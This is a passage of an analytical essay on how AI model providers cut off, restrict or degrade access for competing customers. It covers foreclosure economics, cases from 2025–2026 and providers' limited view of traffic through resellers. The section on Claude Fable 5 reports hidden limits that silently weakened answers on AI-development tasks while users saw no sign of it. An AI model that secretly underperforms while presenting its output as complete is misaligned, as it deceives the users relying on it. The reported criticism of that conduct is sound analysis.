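Besanson then applied the model to real companies, using data from April 2026. The calibration gives a service gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson describes these figures as a comparison of risks under stated assumptions, not as measurements of any company's actual service, but they don't follow from those assumptions.

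For Google, the paper lists an inference share of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and a cost parameter of 1. The product *S* × (1 − *S*) is at most 0.25, when the provider has half the market, so Google's service to itself can't exceed 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.08. The gap can't be larger than that even if rivals get no service, so a gap of 0.27 is impossible. The same calculation limits OpenAI's gap to about 0.094, less than half the figure in the paper.

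The other printed values make the problem worse. An access price of 0.15, an entry probability of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5 give an *R* of 0.0375. Google's rivals would then get service of about 0.19, more than twice the most that Google could give itself. Taken literally, the calibration implies that Google doesn't degrade its rivals' service at all.

Besanson's ranking of the companies also depends heavily on a score for how many products each provider owns, but the formula for the gap doesn't include that score. The paper's estimate that discrimination costs the public about $66 billion a year is no more reliable, because it multiplies user numbers by an assumed loss per user.

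The directions of the effects are more trustworthy. They come from a simple trade-off between winning a rival's users and keeping its payments, and they hold in the equations above if market shares stay the same. A provider has more reason to degrade service when its own application is very profitable and when applications depend heavily on the AI model. It has less reason when access sells for a high price or customers can easily leave. The economic model includes only one provider, so it doesn't account for how far competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would weaken these incentives.

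On this reasoning, the revenue figures Besanson collected are more useful than the calculated gaps. About two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT, while about 80% of Anthropic's came from businesses and API customers. Anthropic therefore had more to lose than OpenAI by treating API customers badly in general. That is less reassuring for coding companies, since Claude Code competes with them directly and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year by February. In April, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code preferential treatment.

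Evidence of that kind would be hard to get. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected the company of moving computing power to stronger models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity or a change in how people used the model could have looked the same to outsiders. To find out, someone would have to send identical requests through the provider's own product and through its API for months, and even then the provider's product might do better because of its instructions or stored data.

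### From poor service to enforcement

Suspending a customer is more drastic than slowing it down, because the provider loses all of that customer's payments. Shapiro's *Testing Vertical Mergers for Input Foreclosure* (2019) sets out a way to judge whether a company would gain by withholding an input from its competitors. The first step is to ask whether the competitors need the input. The next is to estimate diversion, the share of the competitors' lost customers who would move to the company's own product, and multiply it by the profit on each of those customers.

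Shapiro used this method as a witness for the US government when it tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, whose television channels AT&T's competitors also carried. He found that AT&T would not have profited from withholding the channels completely, but predicted that it would charge its competitors more for them. The judge didn't accept his estimates of how many subscribers the competitors would lose without the channels, how many of those would go to AT&T, or how much profit they would bring. To work out whether Anthropic would profit from suspending Cursor, an outsider would need to estimate the same three things, and the two companies would hold most of the data.

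None of these economists modelled the enforcement of a usage policy, but their reasoning extends to it. The numbers in this example are invented. A provider earns a profit of 10 a year from selling access to a customer. If the customer breaks the safety rules, it causes harm of 11, of which the provider bears 4 through lawsuits and bad publicity. If the customer is also a rival, 30% of its users would move to the provider's own application after a cut-off. All of the rival's users would be worth 40 to the provider, so the diverted profit is 12.

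The provider cuts off a customer if the harm it avoids and the profit it diverts add up to more than the 10 it loses. The table shows that total for three kinds of customer.

| Customer | No new law | Neutrality rule | Full liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules, not a rival | 4, keeps access | 4, keeps access | 11, cut off | 11, cut off |
| Breaks the rules, rival | 16, cut off | 4, keeps access | 23, cut off | 11, cut off |
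| Follows the rules, rival | 12, cut off | 0, keeps access | 12, cut off | 0, keeps access |

Without a new law, the provider enforces its rules unevenly, as its competitors fear. It tolerates the violation by the customer that doesn't compete with it and cuts off the rival for the same conduct. It would even cut off a rival that had done nothing wrong if it could find a pretext. Under the single monopoly profit argument, the 12 would fall to zero, but only if the provider could already collect all of that profit through its access price.

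When diversion is above 25%, the provider gains by cutting off any rival, including an innocent one. Below 15%, it tolerates violations by everyone. In between, it cuts off only the rivals that break the rules, so its commercial motive happens to produce the right decision. A rival whose users would mostly stay if it switched to another model is therefore fairly safe from a false accusation, but it may get away with a real violation.

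A neutrality rule that worked perfectly would make the provider ignore the competitive gain of 12. This would protect the innocent rival, but the provider would then tolerate both violators, because the 4 in harm it bears is less than the 10 in fees they pay. Without the rule, the competitive gain gave the provider a reason to enforce against the guilty rival despite the provider's weak interest in safety.

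The rule might not remove that motive entirely. A provider could comply by cutting off every customer that violates its policies, and would still gain 12 for each rival among them. In this example, the provider gains overall only if more than half of the violators are rivals. That would rarely be true for a provider with thousands of customers, unless it wrote a policy that mostly affected its competitors, like the identity check described earlier.

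If liability makes the provider pay for all the harm, its share rises from 4 to 11 and it cuts off both violators. The innocent rival still loses access, though, because the diverted profit alone exceeds 10. Of the four arrangements in the table, only liability combined with neutrality treats all three customers as they deserve.

Heavy liability could also make a provider too quick to cut off customers. If a violation could cost it 100, it would gain by cutting off any customer it thought more than 10% likely to be breaking the rules, and nine in ten of the customers just above that threshold would be innocent. A neutrality rule wouldn't prevent this, because the provider would be equally overcautious with every customer.

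The effect of liability depends on who suffers the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies several competing companies, and assumes that accidents cost those companies money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider still gains from making its model safer, because its customers will pay more for access, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy found that making the provider liable leads to a similar analysis. But the paper concerns lower-impact failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, where the agency itself suffers the reputational damage or penalties. Liability matters much more when the harm falls on outsiders, because customers may then pay nothing extra for prevention.

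### The cost of losing other customers' trust

The illustration leaves out how other customers react when they hear about a cut-off. The provider gains 12 by cutting off the innocent rival and loses 10, for a net gain of only 2. If its other customers also pay 10 each, a one-in-five chance of losing just one of them cancels that gain. A provider with thousands of customers probably takes a much larger risk than that.

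Shapiro observes that executives often feel vulnerable when they have to buy an important input from a competitor. Riordan says that if customers fear an integrated supplier will lower the quality of what it sells them, other suppliers gain market power. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes developers' trust as one of the foundations of Anthropic's rapid growth. When confusion over Claude Code's pricing angered users in April, OpenAI's engineers mocked Anthropic on social media, and their chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged them.

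This restraint is weaker when customers have no safer alternative. A coding company that left Anthropic for OpenAI or Google would still be buying from a competitor. Other customers, such as a hospital that uses Claude to summarise records, may not care how Anthropic treats Cursor, because Anthropic doesn't compete with them. Customers also may not notice if a rival gets slower answers or waits an extra month for higher limits, and they can't punish what they don't notice.

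Fear for its reputation can also stop a provider from enforcing a good rule. Cutting off the guilty rival leaves the provider 6 better off, but if outsiders can't tell whether the accusation is true, they may react as they would to an invented one. A 60% chance of losing one other customer would then be enough to deter the provider from cutting off the rival. The provider could reduce that risk by publishing its evidence, but the evidence may include users' private requests or details that would help other attackers.

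## What the access cut-offs of 2025 and 2026 show

Between June 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic withdrew or limited access to Claude in five publicly known cases that affected its competitors. OpenAI suspended a toy maker in November 2025 for a straightforward safety violation, and announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor. These seven cases are a first check on whether providers act more readily against rivals and how often safety is the reason.

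### Windsurf and its expected owner

On June 3, 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting nearly all of his company's direct access to the Claude 3.x models, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. In May, Anthropic had launched Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access. By then, news outlets had reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

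Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision at a TechCrunch conference two days after Mohan's announcement. He said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use it for customers that would keep working with the company. He added that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The shortage alone doesn't explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, since Kaplan expected to keep working with Cursor, which also competed with Claude Code.

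Windsurf still had some Claude capacity through other companies that hosted the model. It also had its own coding models, offered Google's Gemini, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. Its users could keep working, but anyone who had chosen Windsurf for Claude had a good reason to leave.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf regained direct access to Claude within days. Anthropic may have found more computing power in those six weeks, but the change of owner is the simpler explanation. Devin also competes with Claude Code, so if Anthropic had only wanted Windsurf's users for itself, it would have had much the same reason to refuse Cognition. Anthropic seems to have objected much more to supplying another AI lab than to supplying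 a competing coding tool.

### Competing labs as customers

Wired reported on August 1, 2025 that Anthropic had revoked API access for OpenAI itself. No advance notice was reported. Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

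Both companies may have been describing the same activity. An OpenAI engineer who compares code written by Claude and GPT-5 is evaluating a competitor's model and also learning how to improve OpenAI's own models. Anthropic dealt with this overlap by promising to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. The cut-off probably did OpenAI little damage because it had its own models to use instead.

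In January 2026, xAI staff found they could no longer use Claude in Cursor. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told them in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. Wu expected xAI's productivity to suffer, but thought the block would push the company to build its own coding tools.

Anthropic restricted one company's employees from using Claude through Cursor, another company's product, while Cursor's other users kept access. This was much narrower than suspending the whole product. The case weakens the argument that a provider must either tolerate a violation or cut off an entire platform.

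### Subscriptions in other companies' tools

That same month, Anthropic stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions in other companies' coding tools. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, up to $200, which covers Claude Code. Tools such as OpenCode had let people use these subscriptions by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this without warning, and its filters wrongly banned some users' accounts, which the company said it would restore.

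Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the terms already prohibited the practice. He added that the tools produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data Claude Code sends, so Anthropic struggled to help users who had problems. OpenCode's users could still pay for Claude by usage through the API, and OpenCode soon began to accept ChatGPT subscriptions.

The price difference could be large. If a programmer's monthly use of a model in OpenCode would cost $1,000 at API prices, a $200 subscription could cover the same use in Claude Code. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule, Anthropic would have to justify that difference. It could argue that flat fees only work if most subscribers use less than their allowance, and that automated tools can run all night. But Claude Code can run for hours too, so a limit on each subscriber's total use would address the cost without favouring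 Anthropic's tool.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that made it less helpful for developing advanced AI models. The original wording appears in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. If someone asked for help with a task such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Anthropic's system would weaken the answer. It could do this by altering the request, steering the model's internal processing, or slightly adjusting the model itself. The user would see no sign that anything was missing. For dangerous requests about biology or hacking, however, Fable openly handed the user over to an older model, Opus 4.8.

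*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic justified the limits on safety grounds, saying that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked "commensurate safeguards". It also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Many researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more forgiving. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he accepted that Anthropic's motives might be partly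 competitive but considered them legitimate. He called only the secrecy a serious mistake.

Anthropic's safety argument is coherent, since a company that fears fast AI progress has a reason not to help others accelerate it. But the rule weakened answers based on their subject, regardless of the developer's safeguards. A university researcher or a lab with better protections than Anthropic's would have received the same weakened answers as a reckless lab. Anthropic in effect judged its own safeguards good enough for this research without examining anyone else's, which makes Howard's objection a strong one.

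Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to build. It had chosen hidden safeguards so it could release the model quickly and block fewer harmless requests. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11.

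The limits themselves stayed in place. This is the clearest public example of the quality degradation that economists worry about, although it targeted a type of work rather than a particular customer. Critics learned about it because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Without that disclosure, a user who received a weak answer would probably have blamed the model.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

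SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It gave two examples from Elon Musk's companies. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

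OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of anything, and praised its team. Their contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, which helps explain why OpenAI acted before any new violation. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about 11 weeks, but refused to supply its next model, Astra, at all. It cited a "new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra, the model it placed at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

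OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withdraw its models from Cursor. Its Codex competes with Cursor, and the research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also just fought a bitter court case, which Musk lost in May. Musk responded to the notice with "I couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, but one of Cursor's founders said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

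Cursor had more alternatives than Windsurf had a year earlier. It could still offer Claude, and in July it had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division. Its users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the threat would have hurt Cursor more in June, before it belonged to a company with a frontier model. European law offered Cursor's customers little help, because the EU's rules on switching cloud services only protect customers who want to leave a supplier.

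OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*).

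OpenAI seems to have used the threat of a cut-off to negotiate terms that it couldn't get otherwise. If it had mainly wanted to weaken Cursor, it probably wouldn't have come back with its most capable model. The new terms may well make Astra safer, and they probably also make it harder for SpaceX to train Grok on OpenAI's outputs. Without details of the new protections, outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's original concern they resolve.

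### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Yet the reasoning Anthropic had applied to Windsurf implied that it should leave Cursor too, because Cursor's new owner ran xAI, whose staff Anthropic had blocked in January.

Cursor's size is one likely reason Anthropic kept supplying it, since a cut-off would have lost Anthropic a great deal of revenue. OpenAI's planned departure made the business more valuable, because programmers who used GPT in Cursor would need another model. Critics of foreclosure theory expect suppliers to keep selling to rivals when there is this much revenue to gain.

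A cut-off would also have won Anthropic fewer users than it might have a year earlier. With Grok 4.5 available on every plan, some of Cursor's users would have stayed, and others would have gone to Codex.

Shah and Kalia note that Anthropic also had an ongoing partnership with SpaceX. If it valued that partnership, it had reason to avoid a fight with SpaceX over Cursor. Windsurf had nothing comparable to offer, and its expected owner was Anthropic's main competitor.

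Commercial explanations fit Anthropic's decisions about Cursor and Windsurf better than the more principled one, that Anthropic didn't act against Cursor because it saw no violation. Anthropic hadn't waited for a violation before acting against Windsurf. The public record doesn't show which commercial explanation mattered most.

The case still counts against the simple prediction that a provider with its own application will cut off its rivals, because Anthropic supplied Cursor for at least 18 months after launching Claude Code. The case also suggests that two providers can assess the same customer very differently. If SpaceX was likely to misuse a model's outputs, Anthropic and OpenAI both faced that risk. Neither was a neutral judge of it, because OpenAI had bad experiences with Musk's companies and Anthropic had a partnership with one of them.

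### Suspensions for safety violations

The clearest safety case is OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, a Singapore toy company. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. After the group published its findings, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy took its toys off the market.

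FoloToy put Kumma back on sale within about two weeks. The company said it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards, and its website now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. A short suspension can still be effective if it leads a company to fix its product, but a week is a short time to test a toy that can hold an open-ended conversation with a child.

An outside group, apparently not OpenAI's own monitoring, exposed the problem. FoloToy didn't compete with OpenAI, so OpenAI had no rival's users to gain by cutting it off, but the bad publicity from keeping it as a customer probably far outweighed its fees. The case shows that OpenAI will enforce its policy against a small customer in the news. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI does when a large customer has a similar problem that nobody has reported.

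OpenAI has acted against other small developers. In January 2025 it cut off an engineer who had used ChatGPT to control a motorised rifle. A year earlier it suspended Delphi, a startup that had built a chatbot imitating a presidential candidate.

No large rival platform appears to have publicly lost access for a safety violation. Large platforms may have better safeguards. They can also resolve problems privately, or use safety identifiers to limit a block to individual users. If so, the absence of suspensions would be a sign of good enforcement. But providers might also tolerate violations by customers who pay them a lot, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

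### The stated grounds compared

The table sorts each provider's stated reasons into five grounds: ownership, competing product, capacity, breach of terms and safety.

| Date | Supplier and customer | Notice | Stated grounds | Rivalry | Alternatives left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic, Windsurf | Under 5 days | Capacity, ownership | Coding tools; expected owner a rival lab | Gemini, its own models, some Claude through other hosts | Access restored in July under a different owner |
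| August 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | None reported | Breach of terms, competing product | Models and coding tools | Its own models | Access only for benchmarking and safety tests |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, FoloToy | None reported | Safety | None | Other companies' models | Toy back on sale within about two weeks |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, xAI staff using Cursor | None reported | Competing product, according to Cursor | Models | Grok and other models | Staff blocked; other Cursor users unaffected |
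| January 2026 | Anthropic, subscribers using tools such as OpenCode | None | Breach of terms | Coding tools | Claude's API, ChatGPT subscriptions | Tools had to use the API for Claude |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Fable 5 users developing advanced AI | Disclosed at launch | Safety, breach of terms, competing product | Includes rival labs | Opus 4.8, other companies' models | Limits kept but made visible |
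| August 2026 | OpenAI, Cursor | About 11 weeks | Ownership, breach of terms, safety | Coding tools; owner a rival lab | Claude, Grok, users' own OpenAI accounts | Shutoff cancelled; new agreement in December |

"Breach of terms" is the least informative reason for cutting off access, because the terms contain both safety rules and rules that protect the provider's business. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking a rule that protects Anthropic's business. In Cursor's case, other companies with the same owner allegedly broke the terms.

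The provider cited safety alone in one case, and that customer wasn't a rival. In the six cases that affected competitors, the provider didn't identify any public harm caused by the customer's users. This supports the view that rivalry influences who gets access, and Kaplan came close to saying so when he commented on selling to OpenAI. The cases give less support to the fear that providers disguise commercial decisions as safety decisions. Apart from the Fable 5 limits, where the two reasons are hard to separate, providers mostly gave ownership or contractual reasons openly. Their contracts let them act on those grounds, so they had little need to invent a safety problem.

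Providers have made few doubtful safety claims so far, but a neutrality rule could change that. If the law no longer let Anthropic refuse a customer because OpenAI owns it, citing a safety reason would become much more useful to Anthropic. The record so far is therefore weak evidence of how providers would behave under such a rule.

The seven cases also can't show whether providers enforce *safety* rules evenly. That would require comparing a rival and a non-rival that had broken the same rule in a similar way, and the public record contains no such pair. Comparing OpenAI's treatment of FoloToy and Cursor isn't fair, because FoloToy had sold a toy that gave children dangerous advice, while Cursor had changed owners.

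Six cases are too few to show that providers rarely cut off rivals for safety violations. If one in five cut-offs of rivals were for safety violations, a random sample of six would still include none about a quarter of the time. These six also weren't chosen at random. Anthropic was the supplier in five of them, and most became public because someone with a large audience complained or because the provider announced the cut-off.

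Quieter enforcement leaves no such trace, because a platform that receives a warning and fixes the problem has no reason to advertise it. A rival that never gained access doesn't appear as a cut-off either. This matters more as providers give their most dangerous models only to selected organisations at first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. To judge whether enforcement is even-handed, an outsider would need to know how many warnings, limits and suspensions each provider had imposed, for what conduct, and which of the affected customers competed with the provider.

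## How much a provider can see behind a reseller

When people use a model through a reseller, the provider may not know who sent a request, why they sent it, or what else they have asked for. Even if the provider wants to enforce its rules fairly, it can only act on the misuse it finds.

### Identity, history and purpose

If someone using Cursor asks Claude to look for weaknesses in a hospital's computer network, only Cursor knows who that person is, and Anthropic sees at most an ID code for them.

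Anthropic may also miss the person's history. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who rewords a forbidden request, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model answers. Suppose a provider investigates anyone who sends 50 suspicious requests a month. A person who sends 30 through Cursor, 30 through a cloud platform and 30 through a gateway would not be investigated unless someone connected the three accounts.

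The purpose of a request is even harder to establish. The hospital may have hired this person to test its defences, but the prompt wouldn't prove it, and Cursor might not know either. Anthropic would have the same difficulty if the person were a direct customer, so resellers cause only part of the problem.

### What each route reveals

The table shows who watches the traffic on the main routes to a model, according to the companies' 2026 documentation. On every route, the maker of an application can also close its users' accounts.

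| Route | Who screens for abuse | Who keeps records | What reaches the model's developer | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the provider | The provider | The provider, unless the customer has a zero-retention agreement | Prompts, answers and any user codes | The provider |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, for some models | No prompts or answers | Amazon |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | No prompts or answers | Microsoft |
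| Claude on Microsoft Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic, partly on Azure's servers | Prompts, answers, risk scores and identifiers | Probably Anthropic, which runs the service |
| The most capable Claude and GPT models on Google Cloud | Google and the developer | Google | Unclear for Claude, because the companies' documents conflict | Google |
| A gateway that buys from the provider | The provider, and the gateway if it chooses | The provider, and sometimes the gateway | Prompts, answers and any user codes the gateway sends | The provider can suspend the gateway, and the gateway its customers |

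When Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, launched in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, required customers to opt into sharing their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts and answers would go to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, whereas Anthropic had seen none of the traffic to earlier Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because it was a neutral place between them and the model providers.

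Amazon now monitors traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 itself. It keeps all of this traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what its software flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It doesn't share this content with Anthropic. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*, but it has to trust Amazon to carry out the review.

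Three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model from every customer, citing a US export control directive. Under the present arrangement, Anthropic could do that again, but it couldn't identify a single dangerous user on Bedrock without Amazon's help.

On Microsoft's cloud, how much a provider can see depends on the model. Microsoft promises customers that their prompts to OpenAI's models are not available to OpenAI, and Microsoft's own employees review suspected abuse. Anthropic, however, operates the Claude service itself. Even when Claude runs on Azure's servers, Anthropic reviews the content that its safety systems flag and stores risk scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Buying models through Azure can therefore hide a coding company's prompts from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

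Google's arrangement is less clear. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* also covers other companies' models on the platform formerly called Vertex AI. The document requires customers who use Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's text may be out of date, since Amazon dropped the same requirement, or Anthropic's software may examine the data without removing it from Google's cloud. The arrangement is also confusing because Google sells a separate version of Claude that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

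The cloud companies don't deal with Cursor's users either. If AWS notices possible abuse, it emails the address on the AWS account, which would be Cursor's.

Large customers can often avoid some of the monitoring. By default, Google doesn't log prompts sent to most of its own models by customers who have signed a master agreement instead of accepting its online terms. Microsoft lets its managed customers apply to turn off storage and human review for OpenAI's models, though automated checks may continue. These exemptions protect confidential data, but they mean that a small startup may be monitored more closely than a much larger company.

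When a gateway buys directly from a provider, the provider can see each prompt but not who wrote it. OpenRouter lets developers send a code for each of their users. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes similar codes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a platform can also create a profile for a company to which it resells Claude, with details such as a country and a hashed email address. Anthropic doesn't verify those details, so a careless or dishonest reseller can enter inaccurate ones.

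### Resellers that supply a different model

A provider sees nothing when a reseller advertises the provider's model but runs another one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts, get around regional limits, and don't disclose where their access comes from. It found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers, many by authors in China and other places where providers restrict access.

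From September to December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular reseller services. They gave the services and the official APIs the same questions in mathematics and science, and also tested three of the models on medicine and law. The worst result was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from a US medical licensing exam. It answered 83.82% correctly through Google but only about 37% through the resellers. Huxiu and others quote the largest gap, 47.21 percentage points, but one of the three services averaged only 2.64 points below the official APIs in mathematics and science.

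To check which model was answering, the researchers sent specially chosen questions and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations, or 45.83%, failed this fingerprint test. When the researchers tried the test on endpoints whose identity they knew, 3% of the honest ones failed, a rate that would produce less than one false alarm among 24 on average.

At two of the services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of those services charged the full official price. But in four of the eleven failures, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so some of these sellers may simply have been careless.

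An identity check alone can't establish that customers are getting what they paid for. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, despite its very poor medical results. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers supplied the real model but limited its reasoning time to save money. They couldn't confirm this, and since scores fell by almost the same amount at all three services, a shared supplier might also explain the drop.

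The audit left out Azure and OpenRouter because both disclose where their access comes from, so it can't show how often resellers in general mislabel models. The three services it tested aren't a random sample of unauthorised resellers either.

Mislabelling makes it much harder to work out who is responsible for harm. Suppose a clinic's software buys "GPT-5" from one of these services, gets GLM-4-9B, and gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient would blame OpenAI, whose safeguards and monitoring never applied to the request, and OpenAI would be unable to reproduce the mistake. A provider whose model really did cause harm could also suggest that the reseller had switched models, and the patient would struggle to prove otherwise. The reseller might be impossible to find. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

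Mislabelled models also distort safety research. When Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its responses scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale through Google but about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher testing it through a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it is.

A reseller can do more harm by inserting malicious code into responses than by swapping the model. Huxiu describes another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, which tested 28 paid and 400 free resellers and found nine that inserted such code. A programmer who ran it might reasonably blame the model.

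### Copying through proxy accounts

Some companies use resellers to hide from the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude, spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms.

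That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could produce. Many of the prompts also looked harmless individually. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with each other. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

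A provider can therefore detect large-scale abuse without knowing who its users are, as long as it can see enough of the traffic. But this kind of abuse is unusually visible because it needs so many requests, while a person planning one cyberattack may need only a few dozen. If a cloud platform doesn't share prompts with the provider, the provider depends on the platform to notice the pattern and warn it. Anthropic says it now shares technical signs of copying with cloud companies, other AI developers and the authorities.

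Anthropic is not a neutral accuser, since it competes with all three companies and holds most of the evidence. It had a strong commercial reason to look for this violation, so its success doesn't mean it would look as hard for abuse that harms only the public.

### Maven and the school in Minab

A provider may know who its customer is but not what the customer is doing. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*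 (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Claude may have had no part in it, but months into the war, the head of Anthropic couldn't say. Reading the prompts might not have told him either, because a request to summarise reports about a building needn't mention that someone will use the summary to choose a target. Only Palantir and the military could connect Claude's answers to what happened afterwards, and a military has obvious reasons not to share targeting records with a supplier. A provider can't enforce a rule about such uses without the customer's cooperation.

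### What monitoring reveals about a rival

More monitoring would help with some of these problems, but it would also give a provider a detailed view of its competitors' businesses. If Cursor attaches a code to each user, Anthropic can count Cursor's customers without reading any prompts. If it sees a million codes in October and only 600,000 of them again in November, it knows that four in ten of those users stopped using Claude in Cursor. The prompts would reveal more, including the instructions that Cursor adds to each request, which are a valuable part of its product.

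Anthropic's own investigation shows how much this data can reveal. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These companies were hiding from Anthropic, so it can probably learn at least as much about an honest customer.

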